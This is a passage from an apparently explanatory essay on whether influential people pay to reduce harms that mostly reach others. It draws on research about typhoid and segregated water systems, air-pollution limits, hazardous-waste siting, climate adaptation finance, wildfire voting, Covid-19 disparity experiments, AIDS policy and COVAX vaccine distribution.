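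Mahajan and colleagues defend the use of students on the grounds that political leaders show many of the same biases as the public, and that a treatment effect that is the same for everyone will appear in any sample. The second argument depends on the effect being the same for everyone, and it may not be. A minister who answers to voters, or a company director who answers to shareholders, might react to other people's exposure differently from a student who answers to nobody. Views about the real problem also seem to affect how people play. In the experiment by Burton-Chellew, May and West, players who were more sceptical about climate change cooperated less.

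Finally, the losses are small, and players can lose only money they were given. Reindl's students earned about €19 each, and players in the 34 countries about £5. Fear could make people with a lot at stake fight harder than these players did, but it could also make those who can afford private protection buy it sooner.

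## Pollution and climate adaptation: whether the well-off can escape the harm

Influential people have a selfish reason to pay for mitigation when a harm is likely to spread to them from the people most exposed. That reason weakens if they can escape the harm, perhaps by moving upwind of a factory or building a sea wall. Typhoid, air pollution and climate change differ in how easily rich or powerful people can escape them, so comparing them can test this idea outside the laboratory.

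The test is rough because people who can escape a harm are usually richer than people who can't, and wealth affects public decisions in many other ways. Some laws also protect people whether or not anyone influential is in danger.

### Typhoid and city water

Typhoid fever spreads mainly through water and food contaminated with human waste. American cities were still extending their water mains and sewers in the Jim Crow era, when southern laws enforced racial segregation and officials denied Black residents many public services. In *Water, Race, and Disease*, Troesken (2004) asked why Black life expectancy nevertheless rose sharply early in the twentieth century, and why more Black households gained access to public water and sewers.

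Troesken concluded that cities discriminated much less over water and sewers than one would expect for the period. He drew on disease statistics for Black and white residents, court cases about discrimination in city services, and maps of where each group lived. He argued that white officials were protecting white neighbourhoods. A household without clean water or a sewer could infect households that had both, so even racist officials had a reason to extend the pipes to everyone.

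His comparison of two southern cities shows how much the layout of a city mattered. In the years after Memphis built its sewers, 86 percent of white households and 72 percent of Black households had access. Most of that gap came from Chelsea, an outlying, mostly Black neighbourhood. In the rest of the city, 93 percent of residents had access, whatever their race. In Savannah, which was more segregated, 88 percent of white households and 59 percent of Black households had access.

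Apart from any fear of infection, cities may also have supplied water to Black households because leaving them out saved very little money. A water main can serve every house on a street once a city has laid it. In 1890, the average Black resident of an American city lived in a ward where about 20 percent of the people were Black, compared with 70 percent in 1970. A city that cared only about its white residents would therefore have connected many Black ones anyway, even without any fear of typhoid.

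Officials who feared infection would also have extended the pipes into neighbourhoods where nearly everyone was Black, while officials who were only saving money would have stopped at the edge. What happened in Chelsea fits the money-saving explanation better.

### Why segregated cities built early and finished late

In *Segregation and the Initial Provision of Water in the United States*, Beach, Parman and Saavedra (2018) used data from more than 1,700 cities and towns and found that more segregated places built waterworks earlier. A shorter version, published in 2022, concentrates on 72 cities, including 49 of the 50 largest in 1880. It measures segregation using the handwritten records of the 1880 census. Census takers went door to door, so people on neighbouring lines were usually neighbours, and researchers can count how many Black households lived next to white ones.

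| | Less segregated cities | More segregated cities |
|---|---|---|
| Year the median city began its waterworks | 1869 | 1854 |
| Year typhoid deaths first fell below a common benchmark | 1897 | 1912 |
| Households with running water in 1940 | 98 percent | 94 percent |
| Households with a flush toilet in 1940 | 90 percent | 81 percent |

The more segregated cities started about 13 years earlier, after adjusting for region, population and the Black share of residents. But in any given year their typhoid death rate was about twice as high.

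Beach and colleagues explain this with a model in which officials value connecting white residents more than connecting Black ones. Suppose a city has ten neighbourhoods of equal size, and half of its residents are Black. Officials value connecting an all-white neighbourhood at 80 and an all-Black one at 20, and laying the pipes costs 40 per neighbourhood. If the city is fully integrated, connecting each neighbourhood is worth 50 to them, so they connect all ten and gain 100. If the city is fully segregated, they connect only the five white neighbourhoods and gain 200.

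If the system also needs a pumping station that costs 150, the segregated city builds for its white half and the integrated city builds nothing. If the station's cost later falls to 80, the integrated city also builds, and it connects everybody. Segregation makes the city quicker to start building but less likely to connect everyone, because officials can provide clean water to white residents without providing it to Black ones.

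The officials in this model ignore infection. Suppose instead that they expected each unconnected Black neighbourhood to spread illness to white residents, and valued preventing that illness at 30. Connecting the neighbourhood would then be worth 50 to them, which is more than the cost, so they would finish the network. Troesken thought officials reasoned like this, but the slower progress of the segregated cities suggests that many did not, or took decades to start. Scientists did not establish that bacteria cause such diseases until the 1870s and 1880s, after many cities had begun building.

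White residents of segregated cities may therefore have wrongly believed that they had escaped typhoid. They had clean piped water, but they could still catch the disease from people to whom the city hadn't supplied clean water.

This is plausible but hard to prove from the typhoid figures. On average, only 8 percent of the residents of the 72 cities were Black in 1880. If every Black household had lacked clean water and died of typhoid at five times the white rate, a city's death rate would have risen by about a third, not doubled. Infection passing to white residents could explain some of the rest. So could early construction, because cities that built water systems before the 1870s judged water by its taste, smell and clarity, and may have piped contaminated river water into thousands of homes. The 72 cities are also an imperfect test of Troesken's claim about Jim Crow, because only 12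 were in the South.

Evidence on death rates is also mixed. Research cited by Beach and colleagues found that filtering city water reduced Black and white infant deaths by similar proportions, while chlorinating it narrowed the racial gap.

Together, the two studies suggest that spillover protected Black households best where they lived among white ones. Infection was hard to avoid there and connection was cheap, though nobody can now say exactly how much each mattered. The danger of infection protected Black households less where officials could draw a line on a map between the two groups.

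### Cleaner air under a national limit

Currie, Voorheis and Walker (2023), in *What Caused Racial Disparities in Particulate Exposure to Fall?*, found that differences in income explain almost none of the reason Black Americans breathe dirtier air than white Americans, even though people with more money have more choice over where to live.

The study used satellite images, ground monitors and computer models to estimate fine-particle pollution in each square kilometre of the United States outside Alaska and Hawaii. Fine particles are less than 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to get deep into the lungs. The study combined these estimates with confidential census records and annual surveys showing who lived where between 2000 and 2015.

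In 2000, the air Black Americans breathed contained, on average, 1.6 micrograms per cubic metre more fine particles than the air non-Hispanic white Americans breathed. By 2015 the gap was about 0.5 micrograms. Income, education, home ownership and other personal characteristics never explained more than 8 percent of it. Currie and colleagues still found a gap between Black and white people in the same fifth of the income distribution. Neighbourhood characteristics, such as schooling levels and the share of homeowners, explained about a fifth of the gap in 2000.

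Black families could not escape to cleaner air as easily as white families with similar incomes. Almost all of the difference came from which neighbourhoods people lived in, because Black and white people in the same small census area breathed nearly the same air.

Moving house did little to narrow the gap. If everybody had stayed where they lived in 2000, the gap would have shrunk by 0.89 micrograms instead of 1.02. Most of the improvement came from cleaner air in places where many Black people already lived.

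#### How the Clean Air Act worked

Currie and colleagues attribute much of this improvement to the Clean Air Act. Under the act, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets a nationwide limit on the concentration of each major pollutant. If an area exceeds the limit, the state must produce a plan to clean it up. The EPA can withhold highway money from a state that fails to do so, and it can refuse permits for large new sources of pollution in the area.

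The EPA first adopted a limit for fine particles in 1997. Opponents fought it in court for years, and the agency began enforcing it in April 2005. It found 250 counties in 20 states in violation, mostly in the East and Southeast. Before 2005, fine-particle levels followed similar trends in the regulated areas and the rest of the country. Afterwards, they fell by about 8 percent more in the regulated areas, or 1.2 micrograms per cubic meter. When Currie and colleagues compared areas only with others in the same state and year, the estimate was almost 50 percent smaller, and they treated this more cautious estimate as their main result.

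They calculated that without the new limit, the gap would have narrowed by only 0.23 micrograms between 2005 and 2015. It actually narrowed by 0.59, so the limit accounts for 0.36 of the narrowing, or about 61 percent.

The paper's headline figure of more than 60 percent of the narrowing since 2000 comes from this calculation, which begins in 2005. The same 0.36 micrograms is only about a third of the whole improvement since 2000, though the law's share would be larger if companies cleaned up before enforcement started or other parts of the Act had similar effects earlier. The law clearly helped, but "over 60 percent since 2000" probably overstates what the calculation shows.

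The health benefit was modest. Earlier research estimates that long-term exposure to each additional 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter of air shortens life by 0.61 years. At that rate, narrowing the exposure gap by one microgram adds about 22 days to the life of the average Black American, or about 4 percent of the narrowing in the life expectancy gap between Black and white Americans over the period.

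#### Why a uniform limit helps the most exposed

The rule did not mention race, and within the regulated areas the air improved about equally for Black and white residents. Black Americans gained more as a group because they were more likely to live where the air was dirty enough to break the limit.

The example of the ten people shows why a uniform limit can do this. Suppose a law says that nobody may be left with a loss above 9.1. In the uniform case, where everyone starts with an exposure of 10, the group needs to spend only 0.1 to comply. In the unequal case, the person with an exposure of 91 is entitled to the same protection as everyone else, so the group must spend 9, which is also the efficient amount. The majority would have chosen to spend 2.16, leaving this person with a loss of 28.8.

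A limit of this kind takes the decision about each neighbourhood away from local voters. That doesn't explain why Congress passed the law, since a majority that never breathed dirty air would have had little selfish reason to want it. Voters may have cared about others, or been unsure whether they would live somewhere polluted one day. Many people in polluted areas were white, so the exposed group was also larger and more influential than the gap in average exposure suggests.

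Uniform limits also have weaknesses. The most polluted areas improved less than moderately polluted ones, perhaps because places such as California's San Joaquin Valley are so hard to clean up. The areas that improved most also became whiter, which undid some of the benefit for Black residents. Regulators can enforce a limit only where pollution is measured, and fewer than 20 percent of American counties have a regulatory-grade monitor for fine particles.

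A rule for AI could work in a similar way. If a regulator capped the rate at which hiring software wrongly rejects applicants from any age group, compliance would cost nothing for companies whose software already met the cap and a lot for those whose software wrongly rejected too many older applicants. But somebody would have to test the software separately for each age group, just as somebody has to put a monitor in the polluted county.

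The air-pollution case is therefore better evidence about the effects of law than about the effects of harm spilling over to the well-off, because the gap in exposure narrowed even though white Americans had escaped part of the harm.

### Where companies put hazardous waste

Companies as well as governments decide who is exposed to pollution. *Testing for environmental racism* (Hamilton, 1995) examined where commercial hazardous-waste companies planned to expand between 1987 and 1992. In the zip codes they chose, an average of 25 percent of residents were not white, compared with 18 percent in areas without a net expansion.

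Hamilton tested three explanations. Companies or politicians might discriminate. Richer or better educated people might be willing to pay more for clean surroundings, so that companies built where land was cheaper. Or communities might differ in how likely they are to organise against a new facility, which costs a company money through delays, lawsuits and compensation.

The likelihood of organised opposition best explained the companies' choices. A company that only wants to minimise its costs will avoid people who know how to fight back, even if no official gives anyone's losses a low weight. If two sites are equally suitable, and residents near one could cost the company a million dollars in legal fees, it will build near the other.

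This shows the influence weight operating in a market, and it supports the view that exposed people need power as well as a lot to lose. But the result depends on how well Hamilton could separate a community's readiness to organise from its race and income, since these often go together. Other researchers, using more precise measures of who lives near the facilities, have found that racial differences persist after allowing for economic and political factors. Hamilton's explanation may still hold, but these findings make it unlikely to be the only one.

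When a community keeps a waste facility out, it protects itself, but the waste goes somewhere else. Its campaign is a public good for residents, but for the country as a whole it is closer to private protection, like the shields in the earlier example. The same is true of opposition to data centres if a company that meets resistance in one county builds in the next.

If every community resisted waste disposal, it would become more expensive everywhere and companies would have a reason to produce less waste. When only some communities resist, total waste falls less, and the remaining waste is concentrated near the people least able to object.

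### Climate adaptation as an escape

In climate policy, "mitigation" means specifically cutting greenhouse gas emissions or removing the gases from the air. "Adaptation" means preparing for the warming that happens anyway, for example by building sea walls, planting drought-tolerant crops or warning people about heatwaves. Cutting emissions benefits the whole world, whoever pays, but most of the benefit of adaptation goes to the place that adapts.

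Suppose a country would suffer 2 percent of the world's climate damage, and its government considers only its own country's losses. If it pays to cut emissions, 98 percent of the benefit goes to other countries, so each dollar must prevent more than 50 dollars of damage worldwide to be worthwhile. A dollar spent on its own sea wall only has to prevent more than a dollar of damage at home.

Adaptation is sometimes a public good. A sea wall protects the whole town behind it, and residents may argue about who should pay. Cutting emissions also helps people close to home. The World Health Organization estimates that 1.2 million fewer people would die each year from air pollution if the price of fossil fuels reflected the damage they do to health, according to Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026). Much of that benefit would go to people in the countries that raised the prices.

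#### Who pays for adaptation in poorer countries

It is harder to say who will pay for protection when the people who need it can't afford it. Cutting emissions in a poor country protects a rich donor from climate change at least a little, while an adaptation project there, such as a drainage system, gives the donor almost no protection. If people mainly pay to reduce harms that can reach them, we should expect rich countries to be especially reluctant to fund adaptation abroad.

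The latest figures from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) are consistent with that. Its Adaptation Gap Report for 2026, published in November, estimates that developing countries will need about $305 billion a year by 2035. According to allAfrica (2026), developed countries provided between $28.2 billion and $31.7 billion in 2024, about a tenth of that amount. This was only $1 billion more than in 2023.

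| International public finance for adaptation | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Provided in 2024 | $28.2–31.7 billion |
| Goal for 2025, agreed in 2021 | $40 billion |
| Expected in 2035 if countries meet their newer goal of tripling it | $85–120 billion |
| Needed by 2035 | about $305 billion |

Even the tripled amount would cover only 20 to 29 percent of the need, because inflation will have reduced what the money can buy. The $305 billion estimate also leaves out the needs of private companies in these countries, which could double it.

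The previous year's edition put the need at over $310 billion, 12 times what governments were then providing, according to UNEP Copenhagen Climate Centre's *Slow climate adaptation threatening lives and economies* (2025). In the newer figures, the need is about ten times the finance. Since finance grew by only $1 billion, most of the apparent progress must come from revised estimates.

Finance between developing countries grew from $3.8 billion in 2019 to $9.6 billion in 2024. Countries that are more exposed themselves may be more willing to help others, but trade, diplomacy and economic growth in the larger developing countries could explain the rise equally well.

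The main objection to using these figures as evidence about escape is that rich countries are reluctant to give most kinds of foreign aid, so a shortfall in adaptation finance might show only that voters dislike sending money abroad. Comparing it with finance for cutting emissions in the same recipient countries would be fairer, since those cuts benefit donors too. Rich countries have given more for cutting emissions than for adaptation, as one would expect if they cared mainly about their own exposure. But lenders may prefer a solar farm to a flood barrier simply because the farm's owner can repay a loan by selling electricity, while a village can't easily repay one for a barrier.

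Global Issues reports that weak institutions, as well as a lack of money, are slowing the work, so even generous donors might not close the gap quickly.

#### Does adaptation reduce support for cutting emissions?

Rich countries that can adapt may have less reason to cut their emissions. In the 34-country game, many players bought private protection even though this often left everyone poorer. A rich country with a good sea wall might seem to be in a similar position.

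Suppose that, in the uniform case with ten voters, six pay for adaptation that halves their own exposure from 10 to 5. They now vote for total mitigation spending of 6.1 instead of 9. The efficient amount also falls, because the group has less to lose, but only to 7.4. The fall from 9 to 7.4 is therefore sensible, but the further fall to 6.1 comes from the six ignoring the four who couldn't afford to adapt. Those four each bear a cost of 2.02, compared with 1.9 before anybody adapted.

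Support for cutting emissions can fall without the vote becoming inefficient. If all ten had adapted in the same way, the vote and the efficient amount would both have been 6.1. The vote differs from the efficient amount when adaptation is unequal and the people who have adapted are in the majority.

Adaptation could also increase support for cutting emissions. A sea wall built for half a metre of sea-level rise is worth much less if the sea rises by two metres, so people who have paid for one have a new reason to support emissions cuts. LSE's *adaptation does not keep pace with increasing climate impacts* makes the related point that adaptation will remain feasible only if countries also cut emissions strongly. Planning a sea wall may also make climate change seem more real to people who had not thought much about it.

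Researchers have tested the worry in survey experiments that tell some people about adaptation and then ask everyone about cutting emissions. Most have found that the information does not reduce support, and in some cases it has increased support. This is somewhat reassuring, but the participants only read about adaptation and had not paid for protection or lived with it. In the laboratory games, where people did pay, private solutions drew money away from shared ones. Those private solutions protected people more completely than most adaptation does, however, since a player who bought one lost nothing when the group failed.

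A better test would compare how people vote on climate measures in places that have recently finished a large flood barrier and in similar places still waiting for theirs. The comparison would work only if the order in which towns got their barriers was unrelated to their politics.

### Wildfires and votes in California

Living through a disaster may change people's minds more than reading about one. *Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas* (Hazlett and Mildenberger, 2020) tests this with real votes, using the timing of wildfires in California.

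California lets its citizens vote directly on proposed laws. Hazlett and Mildenberger studied four environmental measures from three elections, and all four measures would have cost money. One of them, Proposition 87 in 2006, would have taxed California's oil producers at 1.5 to 6 percent to pay for $4 billion of clean energy spending.

Support for these measures was 5 to 6 percentage points higher among people living within five kilometres of a recent fire. The effect shrank with distance and was close to zero beyond 15 kilometres. The study relied on the timing of fires, so lasting differences between communities, such as wealth, are less likely to explain the result than in a simple comparison of burned and unburned places.

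The effect was concentrated in areas that vote Democratic and was nearly zero in Republican areas. 2035 Initiative's *Wildfires make Democrats but not Republicans more likely to vote for climate* interprets this as a difference between voters who already accept climate science and those who don't. People who think a fire had nothing to do with the climate have no reason to vote for clean energy because of it, although they may well want firebreaks or more firefighters.

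Harm that spreads to powerful people therefore gives them a reason to act only if they recognise its source, and party loyalty can affect that recognition as much as scientific knowledge did when typhoid was common.

The Democrats' response is also hard to explain by self-interest. A tax on oil producers in one state would do almost nothing to prevent the next fire in a voter's valley, and clearing brush near the town would do more. The fires probably changed how urgent climate change seemed to these voters, or how much they cared about it, more than what they could gain from climate policy.

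The study is limited because it counts votes by area, not by person. Republicans living in Democratic areas may have responded to a fire, or Democrats in Republican areas may not have. A survey of individuals was more hopeful. Researchers led by Iris Hui asked 1,042 people about their experience of wildfires and their views on policy, and found that personal experience may narrow the gap between the parties, according to Stanford News. But people's politics may affect how they remember a fire and how they answer a survey. The ballot results have the advantage of recording how people voted when a measure would cost something.

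Whichever result is closer to the truth, the effect on an election also depends on how many voters were exposed. If 4 percent of a state's voters lived within five kilometres of a recent fire, an increase of 6 points among them would add about a quarter of a point to the statewide vote. That could decide a very close election, but exposure this concentrated will rarely produce a majority by itself. Smoke reaches many more people than flames do, but the effect falls rapidly with distance, which suggests that fires change few votes among people who live farther away.

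### Escape, wealth or law

These cases differ in how well they separate the chance of escape from other explanations.

| Harm | Could influential people escape? | What happened | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typhoid on racially mixed streets | Hardly | Cities connected most Black households | Extra connections were cheap |
| Typhoid in segregated cities | Partly, though perhaps less than they thought | Cities built early but were slow to connect everyone | Early waterworks may have supplied dirty water |
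| Fine particles | Partly | The gap between Black and white Americans narrowed by about two-thirds | A national limit applied whoever was exposed |
| Hazardous waste | Yes, by organising | Companies expanded where they expected less opposition | Discrimination or cheaper land |
| Climate change in poorer countries | Partly, by adapting at home | Donors provide about a tenth of what is needed | Rich countries give little aid of any kind |

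Wealth is a serious alternative explanation for the last two rows. Poor neighbourhoods have cheaper land as well as fewer lawyers, and poor countries would struggle to pay for sea walls even if the sea threatened rich countries just as much. Wealth is a weak explanation for unequal exposure to air pollution, because the gap between Black and white people with similar incomes was nearly as large as the overall gap.

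The law explains the air-pollution result better than the ability of the well-off to escape pollution does. The limit on fine particles required states to clean up places that their most influential residents could avoid, and it continued to do so after 2005 without a new vote for each county. This is a limited exception to the view that action depends on harm reaching the powerful, because passing the law still took influence and the EPA had to defend the limit in court.

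The water studies offer the clearest evidence that it matters whether the well-off can escape a harm, because the service and the disease were the same but the results varied with how far apart the two groups lived. If infection crossed between neighbourhoods, though, even a selfish official should have extended the pipes to everyone. Many didn't, which suggests that the powerful respond to the harm they expect to reach them, which may be much less than the harm that actually reaches them.

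## Pandemics: whether people act against harm that falls mainly on others

City officials who left Black neighbourhoods without clean water probably misjudged their own danger. In a pandemic, millions of people have to judge their own danger too, and they may be less willing to wear masks or accept lockdowns if they think the disease mostly kills other people. Researchers tested this during the Covid-19 pandemic, after the American press began reporting in April 2020 that Black people were dying at much higher rates than white people. Several teams gave this news to some white Americans but not others, then compared the two groups' support for precautions.

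### Telling white Americans about the racial gap

Self-interest alone predicts a small drop in support. According to MIT News' *Study reveals mixed reactions about Covid-19 health disparities*, Black Americans had died of Covid-19 at 2.5 times the rate of white Americans by the summer of 2020. If Black people are 13 percent of the population and everybody else died at the white rate, a white person who knew only the national average would learn that their own risk was about 16 percent lower than they thought. If exposure fell by that much for each of the ten people in the uniform case, they would vote to spend 8.1 instead of 9. A much larger drop would need another explanation, such as prejudice, and a rise in support would suggest concern for the people in more danger.

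Skinner-Dorkenoo, Sarmal and colleagues (2022), in *Highlighting COVID-19 racial disparities can reduce support for safety precautions*, found that reading about these disparities could reduce white US residents' support for precautions. In the ten days before the 2020 presidential election, they randomly assigned 1,505 white US residents to read one of three articles about the pandemic. One article did not mention race. Another reported that Covid-19 had infected and killed disproportionate numbers of people from racial minorities. The third also explained that long-standing inequalities in health care had contributed to this disparity. Participants then rated their support for precautions such as mask requirements and stay-at-home orders on a scale from 1 to 5.

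Average support for precautions was 4.29 among those whose article did not mention race, 4.15 among those who read about the racial gap, and 4.05 among those who also read the explanation. Support remained high in every group, and the largest difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals' answers vary. Skinner-Dorkenoo and colleagues had thought the explanation might increase support, because in their earlier survey of 498 people, those who knew more about the causes of the gap had supported precautions more. They suspect it had the opposite effect because it suggested that the pattern was permanent and would not shift towards white people.

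The difference of 0.24 is probably too large. The analysis held constant how much participants knew about the causes of the gap, but the third article had increased that knowledge by 0.25 on a seven-point scale. Since better-informed people supported precautions more, holding knowledge constant removed a part of the article's effect that raised support. If knowledge mattered as much as in the earlier survey, the true difference would be about 0.17.

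Harell and Lieberman (2021), in *How information about race-based health disparities affects policy preferences*, found that white people's reactions to learning about the racial gap in COVID-19 deaths depended on their feelings towards Black people. They surveyed 3,961 American adults in August and September 2020, and asked them to rate their feelings towards racial groups from 0 to 100 before telling some of them about the gap. Among white respondents who were told, those with warm feelings towards Black people became more supportive of a strong public health response, while those with colder feelings saw less risk and became less supportive. Only about 15 percent of white respondents had an unfavourable view of Black people. Black respondents who hadn't known about the gap became more aware of the danger to themselves.

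Stephens-Dougan (2022), in *White Americans' Reactions to Racial Disparities in COVID-19*, found a similar split among 591 white Americans in May 2020. All read about Covid-19 cases and deaths in several states, and half also read about the racial gap. Reading about the gap had no effect on average opinion. But Stephens-Dougan had also asked respondents how hardworking and intelligent they thought Black and white people were, and 26 percent rated Black people lower on at least one trait. Among the most prejudiced respondents, reading about the gap raised the probability of calling masks unimportant from 46 to 75 percent. Among unprejudiced respondents, the probability went from 41 to 37 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

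The 75 percent figure applies only to the most prejudiced category. In *White Americans’ Reactions to Racial Disparities in COVID-19 — Corrigendum* (2022), Stephens-Dougan explained that this category contained only people who had rated Black people lower on both traits. By the same model, the share calling masks unimportant would rise from about 44 to 57 percent among people who had rated Black people lower on just one trait. If 26 percent of white Americans were prejudiced in one of these ways, the overall share would rise by roughly one to five points, which an experiment of this size would probably not detect. The 75 percent figure is also uncertain, because the corrected standard errors are larger than the originals and the most prejudiced group contained at most about 150 people, split between the two versions of the text.

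### Why the experiments disagree, and whether behaviour changed

All three experiments found that some white people became less supportive of precautions after learning about the racial gap, but only Skinner-Dorkenoo and colleagues found a drop in average support among white people. This difference could be due to chance, because the article that reported the gap without explaining it lowered support by about a sixth of a standard deviation, and an experiment with 591 participants would miss an effect that small about half the time. The samples also differed. Skinner-Dorkenoo and colleagues recruited people through MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and their participants were younger and poorer than white Americans in general. The other two teams used samples designed to represent the population.

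The closest thing to a replication is *Does highlighting COVID-19 disparities reduce or increase vaccine intentions?* (Fox, Choi and colleagues, 2022), which surveyed 1,353 people in New York State shortly before the first vaccine became available. Some read that racism had caused a racial gap in Covid-19 and that experts wanted vaccine outreach to concentrate on disadvantaged minorities. Others read about priority for health workers. The two groups were equally likely to say they would get vaccinated, including among white respondents and among Trump voters. An experiment registered by Ali (2021), *Does information about the disproportionate burden of COVID-19 on blacks and whites*, used a more informative design. It told some of its 1,862 respondents about states where the disease fell disproportionately on Black people, and others about states where it fell disproportionately on white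 people. The registry entry lists no paper or results.

Most of these studies asked only about opinions. *Effect of Physician-Delivered COVID-19 Public Health Messages and Messages Acknowledging Racial Inequity* (Torres, Ogbu-Nwobodo and colleagues, 2021) also measured behaviour, among 18,223 Black and white adults without a college degree. Doctors explained the disease in short videos, and one version added that Black people were three times as likely as white people of the same age to catch it and four times as likely to die. The team counted how many links to further information participants requested, and measured what they would pay for good masks with a lottery in which answering honestly was the best strategy. A few days later, the team asked some participants how often they wore masks, washed their hands and kept their distance.

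Overall, the Covid-19 videos improved viewers' knowledge and made them slightly more willing to pay for masks. White participants offered $13.26 on average after watching them, compared with $12.68 after videos about diet, exercise and sleep. Mentioning the racial gap had no detectable effect on what people knew or did.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of learning about the racial gap |
|---|---|---|
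| Skinner-Dorkenoo and colleagues | 1,505 white US residents | Support for precautions fell by 0.14 to 0.24 on a five-point scale |
| Harell and Lieberman | 3,961 US adults | Support rose among white people with warm feelings towards Black people, and fell among those with cold ones |
| Stephens-Dougan | 591 white Americans | No average change, but prejudiced respondents valued masks less |
| Fox and colleagues | 1,353 New York State residents | No change in vaccination plans |
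| Torres and colleagues | 18,223 Black and white adults | No detectable change in knowledge or behaviour |

The results for behaviour may be too reassuring. A mask partly protects the person who wears it, so someone may buy one while opposing a rule that protects everybody. The argument about majorities depends on support for public rules, and none of the experiments measured how people voted.

### AIDS and ethnic boundaries

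In his book *Boundaries of Contagion* (2009), Lieberman had studied why some governments acted against AIDS much earlier and more forcefully than others. He told Méndez-Beck, in *COVID-19 Governance Series*, that descriptions of Covid-19 as an Asian virus, and then as a disease of people of colour, reminded him of the group blame that had led to denial about AIDS.

Lieberman argued that strong ethnic boundaries, the laws and customs that sort people into groups and keep them apart, slow a government's response to an epidemic. Where they are strong, people talk about the epidemic as the problem of particular groups. Groups that seem safer see little reason to pay for a response, while leaders of the blamed groups may play down the disease to protect their people's reputation. The book supported this with statistical comparisons of developing countries and detailed studies of Brazil, India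 and South Africa. Brazil, where Lieberman judged the boundaries to be weak despite large racial inequalities, guaranteed free antiretroviral treatment by law in 1996. South Africa, where apartheid had written racial boundaries into law, had a far higher rate of infection but did not approve a national treatment programme until 2003.

South Africa is a difficult case for the voting argument. Most people with HIV there were Black, and Black voters had been the majority since 1994, so a selfish majority should have demanded treatment. Lieberman's theory suggests why the government resisted providing it. President Thabo Mbeki questioned whether HIV caused AIDS, and treated much of the standard account as a racist stereotype about Africans. Highly exposed people press less for mitigation if admitting their exposure would shame them.

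Other explanations focus on leaders and activists. *Mortal Combat* (2007), by the economist Nicoli Nattrass, emphasised the AIDS denialism of Mbeki and his health minister. South African policy improved quickly after Mbeki left office in 2008, though the country's ethnic boundaries had not changed. Brazil also had a constitution that made health care a right, and a strong movement of activists and doctors who insisted on it. Uganda is one of the most ethnically diverse countries, yet its government began a vigorous campaign in the 1980s. Ethnic boundaries probably make action less likely, but these cases suggest that leaders and activists can make a bigger difference.

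### Older people and Covid restrictions

The response to Covid-19 seems to contradict the idea that people neglect harm to others. A review by Levin and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the disease killed about one in 10,000 infected people aged 25 and about 15 percent of those aged 85, a far larger gap than the one between races. In the United States, roughly four-fifths of Covid-19 deaths in 2020 were among people 65 or older, who make up about a sixth of the population. Yet governments closed schools for more than 1.5 billion pupils and students and ordered people of working age to stay at home, so much of the burden fell on those in least danger.

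Older people have political influence. In the 2020 US election, 76 percent of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51 percent of those under 25. Their influence weights were therefore above average, as was their exposure, and this combination raises spending in the formula. But they were a minority of voters almost everywhere, and China and Vietnam imposed some of the strictest restrictions without competitive elections. Votes may have affected how long restrictions lasted more than whether governments imposed them.

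Family ties probably explain more. Nearly everybody has parents or grandparents, and most people expect to grow old, while many white Americans have few close ties with Black people. In the ten-person example, it was enough for the majority to care about the exposed person's losses a tenth as much as their own, and most people care far more than that about their mothers. This difference could also explain why news of a racial gap lowered some people's support even though the age gap was widely known. Stephens-Dougan suggested testing this by telling people about age disparities instead of racial ones.

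Care homes show the limits of this concern. The International Long-Term Care Policy Network estimated that care-home residents accounted for about two-fifths of Covid-19 deaths in 22 countries by January 2021. Early in the pandemic, many governments were slow to provide homes with tests and protective equipment. Residents had families too, but relatives could not see what was happening inside, and the staff who had to ask for supplies had little political influence.

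Younger people had a selfish reason to accept restrictions, because when older patients filled intensive care wards, there was less room for people injured in car crashes or waiting for cancer surgery. The British government made this connection explicit in its slogan "Stay home, protect the NHS, save lives". This spillover is strong because it affects even people who would barely notice the infection. The timing of later decisions fits this explanation. England ended its remaining legal restrictions in February 2022, when vaccines had greatly reduced the pressure on hospitals, although Covid-19 was still killing many older people. In the United States, Covid-19 contributed to more than 240,000 deaths that year. But vaccines had also made older people much safer, and many people were tired of restrictions, so we can't tell from the timing how much each of these mattered.

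The Chinese authorities published figures in February 2020 that showed far higher death rates among older patients, so governments could already know who was most in danger before most countries locked down. Many people still did not grasp the difference. In a Gallup survey with the investment company Franklin Templeton in July 2020, Americans estimated on average that people aged 55 and over accounted for a little more than half of Covid-19 deaths, when the true figure was 92 percent. Young people who overestimated their own danger had a selfish reason to support restrictions.

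Of the four explanations, spillover to hospitals and family ties best fit the whole record, because they still applied after the age gap became clear and in countries without elections. They suggest that people are most willing to protect a more exposed group when its members are their relatives and when the group's illness uses up something everyone needs. Misjudged risk probably added to early support.

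### Vaccines and COVAX

Neither condition holds as strongly between countries. Few voters in rich countries have relatives in poor ones, and a full hospital in Malawi does not delay surgery in Denmark. Rich countries still had some selfish reason to help vaccinate the rest of the world, because a more dangerous variant could develop anywhere and cross borders, and sick workers abroad disrupt trade.

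Rich countries helped everyone else most by paying for research. The US government committed as much as $18 billion to developing and buying vaccines quickly. The whole world could benefit from the resulting knowledge once one or two vaccines worked, which made it a best-shot public good, but each dose could go to only one person.

Governments therefore competed for doses. In January 2021, researchers at Duke University found that high-income countries, with 16 percent of the world's people, had bought 60 percent of all doses purchased. The World Health Organization (WHO), the vaccine fund Gavi and the research funder CEPI had set up COVAX in 2020 to prevent this by buying vaccines jointly and sharing them out, with enough in the first stage for about a fifth of each country's population. Donors would pay for 92 poorer economies. But rich countries could join COVAX and still sign their own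 contracts, and most of the large buyers did.

| COVAX doses | Number |
|---|---|
| Target for the end of 2021 | 2 billion |
| Forecast for 2021, made in September of that year | about 1.4 billion |
| Delivered by mid-January 2022 | 1 billion |
| Delivered by the end of 2023, when COVAX closed | nearly 2 billion |

COVAX delivered less than half of its target on time and took about two more years to deliver the rest. By the end of 2021, about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one vaccine dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries.

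Rich countries' purchases were only part of the reason. India's government restricted exports from the Serum Institute, COVAX's largest expected supplier, during a severe wave of infections in the spring of 2021. Its decision suggests that governments put their own citizens first when doses are scarce, whether or not their countries are rich. COVAX also received much of its money too late to sign early contracts.

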